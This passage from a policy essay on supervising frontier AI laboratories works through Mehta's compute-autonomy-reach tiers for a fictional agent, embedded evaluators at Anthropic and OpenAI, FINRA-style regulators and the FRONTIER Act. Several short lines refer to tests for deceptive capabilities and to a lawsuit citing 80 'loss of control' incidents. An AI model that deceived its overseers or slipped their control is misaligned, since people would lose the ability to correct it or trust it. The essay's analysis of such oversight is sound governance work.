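The alignment robustness score, from 0 to 1, records how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and during long tasks.

### Working the example

Mehta's appendix applies these measures to Model X, a fictional research agent that about 400 researchers use inside a designated laboratory. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its autonomy is probably 0.70, but could be from 0.55 to 0.85 because the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the model can do with its tools. Its reach is probably 0.15, but could be from 0.10 to 0.25. Only staff use it, but it writes code into a pipeline that feeds production systems.

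The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵.

| Values used | Calculation | ECAR | Strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Autonomy at the top of its range | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.15 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Reach at the top of its range | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.25 | 5.25 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Both at the top | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

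Mehta uses the last row, so a laboratory that withholds information faces stricter controls. The appendix attributes the result to partial disclosure of the model's tools, but uncertainty about reach matters more. Even if the laboratory established that autonomy was 0.70, the highest estimate of reach would keep Model X in the strictest tier. If it instead showed that reach was at most 0.19, the model would leave that tier even at the highest estimate of autonomy. A manager who wanted looser controls would therefore focus on the estimate of reach.

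The testing record falls short as well:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team, with full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outsiders, who can retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute, limited to queries | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the laboratory is 412 short. The national institute could make up the shortfall with another 1,030 hours of testing at its present level of access, or 412 with full access. The laboratory could also make it up with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, which ten people could complete in less than a month. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier tests, but a separate minimum for independent testing would more reliably prevent the laboratory from making up the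 shortfall with its own staff alone.

Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75. Given these results together, it would lose write access to most outside networks, and its access to the production pipeline would be suspended until an audit. The laboratory could not give it more users or tools, and would have to arrange an independent evaluation before anyone reconsidered its tier.

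Mehta chose these weights and thresholds as illustrations, and nobody has calibrated them against evidence of harm. If the laboratory's own testers were weighted at 0.65 instead of 0.3, the same testing record would score 1,008 and pass.

### When capabilities surge

Bank regulators can demand extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. Mehta proposes tightening controls in the same way when AI capabilities surge across the industry, and relaxing them when progress slows. An index would track the growth of ECAR at designated laboratories, along with benchmark results and any crossing of preset danger thresholds. Officials would have to respond to the index publicly but could decide how much to tighten controls.

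Because autonomy and reach are scored on relative scales, a model could leave the strictest tier even though nobody had changed it. If a rival built an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's highest autonomy score would fall from 0.85 to 0.425 and its ECAR to 3.2 × 10²⁵, which would take it out of that tier. The surge index might lead officials to tighten the controls again, but a fixed scale would avoid the problem.

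Laboratories would also have an incentive to manipulate the scores, as banks do with their own risk models. International standards now stop a bank's models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta would have each laboratory publish its own ECAR beside one calculated from standard tables, so outsiders could see any gap.

The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta suggests two Commerce Department bodies to run it in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither can enforce the controls or compel companies to report AI incidents. Mehta also raises the objection that ratios and tiers could look more rigorous than they are, and answers that pilot exercises would test the measures before anyone relied on them. Until then, the scores would be most useful for making laboratories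 write down their assumptions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Anthropic began in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

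Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the case for such deep access. Some evidence about risk is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so outsiders have to read it and report their conclusions. Tests of finished models also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose during development.

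Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners stationed in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is fair for access, but METR has less power than a bank examiner because it works by agreement with the company and its main sanction is publication. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

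Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish its review of one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The more than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

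OpenAI's programme is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. If an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo's staff without the company's prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told the broadcaster that no assessor can read OpenAI employees' internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

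These limits matter for finding overrides because colleagues would probably discuss a skipped review or the sudden transfer of a safety specialist in their messages long before either appeared in a report. The commentator thezvi notes that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's stronger promise.

A government can get a company's internal records without its agreement. In the week OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company, and Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A lawsuit can force OpenAI to hand over internal messages, but the court will examine them long after the decisions were made.

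### An industry regulator under official supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. In the summer of 2026, Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another version, which the White House was reviewing in July.

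Under Google's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to sell a model in the United States.

Thomas gives the most complete design. Every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ FLOP would have to join a regulatory body. Models would need to pass safety tests before use, even if the company never sold them. On the body's board, directors from outside the industry would outnumber those elected by developers. A company could appeal a ruling to the board, then to the supervising agency, and then to a federal court. The agency could write its own rule if the body failed to produce one, and could suspend a model already on the market after a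 major violation.

Only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version, and that agencies could buy only from companies that follow its standards.

### Examiners and thresholds

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, has proposed government examiners modeled on bank supervisors. They would avoid the conflict of interest in an industry-funded body, but Congress would have to give them a right of entry and the power to act on what they found.

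A supervisor would also need a rule for choosing which companies to supervise. Greg Jensen, an investment chief at the hedge fund Bridgewater, has suggested a threshold of 5% of computing capacity. At most twenty companies could meet it at once, and the capacity needed to meet it would rise as the industry grew. But if total capacity doubled, a company could double its own without moving any closer to the threshold. Officials would have to decide whether capacity belongs to the company that owns the chips or the one that rents them. If they counted only owners, they might designate a cloud provider and miss its largest customer.

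Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that governments should regulate large AI developers as firms rather than regulate individual models. The rules could apply, for example, to companies that spend $1 billion a year on AI research. A company might stay below a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per model by training two models at 6 × 10²⁵ each, but it would find $1 billion of spending harder to hide. Firm-based regulation also suits the problem of overrides, because a supervisor can examine how a company makes decisions about all its models. Its weakness is that it could miss a small company that builds one dangerous model cheaply.

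### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals in December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the Act's main duties as risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, which would fall most heavily on the largest developers. The government would license competing private organisations to check the companies, and could revoke the licence of any that did the job poorly.

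Companies and checkers would both answer to the same standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". "Adequate" is about as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "sufficiently". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed checkers, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to act earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A four-week disagreement over filters would probably never meet that threshold.

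The bill's prospects changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, had reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without him. Her version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects the Democrat Frank Pallone to take over in January as chair of the committee that holds the bill. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

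In September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

| Proposal | Who supervises | What they could stop | Legal basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Outside groups that the company chooses | Nothing directly | Agreement with the company | Under way at Anthropic; narrower pilots at OpenAI |
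| Mehta's buffers | A government coordinator | A model's access to tools, networks and new users | None at first | Academic proposal |
| Hughes's examiners | Government staff | Whatever Congress allowed | A new statute | Proposal |
| Jensen's 5% threshold | Whichever agency Congress chose | Nothing by itself | A new statute | Proposal |
| FINRA-style body | An industry-funded body under a government agency | Models that fail its tests | A new statute for binding rules | No statute |
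| Firm-based regulation | Whichever agency Congress chose | Whatever Congress allowed | A new statute | Partly reflected in state laws that use revenue thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private checkers, under the government | Little before a catastrophe is imminent, on Fathom's reading | H.R. 9925, if passed | In a House committee, under revision |
| Senate draft | The federal government | Unsafe models | A new statute | Not law |

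Only the embedded evaluators are at work, and they have the least power to stop anything.

### Objections to supervision

Companies may come to control their supervisor, and the risk is greatest if they fund it. The Council on Foreign Relations experts compare a company-funded body to the credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 crisis took fees from the issuers they rated. The experts propose funding safety standards with money from outside the industry and using the companies' money for shared testing equipment. Thomas relies on a majority of independent directors to limit the companies' influence. Those precautions would help, but the New York Fed's bank supervisors were too deferential even though they were public employees.

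Mehta also considers the opposite danger, that a government might use safety reports to spy on developers or punish those out of political favour. The Fable 5 suspension makes this harder to dismiss, because officials stopped a product without a public test of its safety. Limits on how officials may use the reports, and a right to challenge decisions in court, would protect companies better than they were protected in June.

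Compliance costs can also protect the largest companies from smaller competitors. A fixed cost of $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $500 million. Thomas replies that such costs are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, which is convincing for companies already at that scale but less convincing for a firm trying to reach it. He would have the government agency set the membership threshold, because existing members would have an incentive to set it in their own favor.

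Few people can do this work, and AI companies employ most of them. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, far above what Congress normally allows civil servants to earn. A hundred such engineers would cost $100 million a year, which a 0.1% levy on $100 billion of computing services would cover. Money does not solve the whole problem, because the new examiners would come from the companies they supervise and might hope to return.

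Supervision may also be too slow. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent months on a single agreement, whereas OpenAI was considering the release of Astra's successor within weeks. Mehta proposes recalculating buffers over weeks or a few quarters and tightening controls immediately after a dangerous test result. This would be fast enough only if the controls take effect without a long argument about the result.

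A developer might move to a country with looser rules. Thomas would require cloud companies and other businesses in the United States to offer only models that meet American standards, wherever the developer is based. That would cover most business customers, though individuals could still get around it. Control over chips also makes moving harder. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. But licensing records show that the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May, so this power depends heavily on the government's other aims.

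The hardest objection to answer is that there is no agreed measure of safety. The Council on Foreign Relations experts note that models become too capable for existing benchmarks, results are reported without their uncertainty, and a certificate can expire when a company changes its system. Bank risk weights are also rough, but regular losses eventually expose bad ones. Mass-casualty attacks are too rare to expose errors in Mehta's weights. A supervisor could still enforce narrower rules by checking whether a review took place before release, whether the automatic stop worked in drills, and whether outside testers got past the filters more often than the company's own limit allows.

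### What would help a board

Advance notice of changes would probably help directors most. In the hypothetical case, a 60-day notice period would have kept the loosened biology threshold from applying to the 1 March release, and a supervisor with the right to object would also have asked why the change was so urgent.

Examiners could look for skipped reviews, as internal auditors would, and write to the board directly. Letters may not be enough, since Silicon Valley Bank's directors received many from supervisors before the bank failed, so a serious finding should have an automatic consequence. For example, a model whose filters failed the required test might get no new users until it passed, whether or not the chief executive agreed.

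Such a rule would also help a careful board answer the argument about competitors, because every designated company would face the same delay. In the earlier example of Alder and Birch, Alder could pause without losing three points of market share to its rival. The licensed safety officers in Thomas's plan might also help, because an officer who refused to sign off an evaluation would have a professional licence to protect and a qualification that other employers recognised.

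Several other tools would mostly duplicate existing ones. The White House Accord already provides for audits and board committees, so another committee, or another auditor checking compliance with the company's own rules, would add little. A federal incident-reporting system would add paperwork unless it replaced some of the state deadlines, and Trahan's revision would leave the stricter state laws in force.

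Supervision could weaken a board if directors relied on a supervisor's approval instead of their own judgement, as some bank managers may have done with their risk officers. To avoid this, the board committee could record its own decision on a release, with reasons, before seeing the supervisor's decision.
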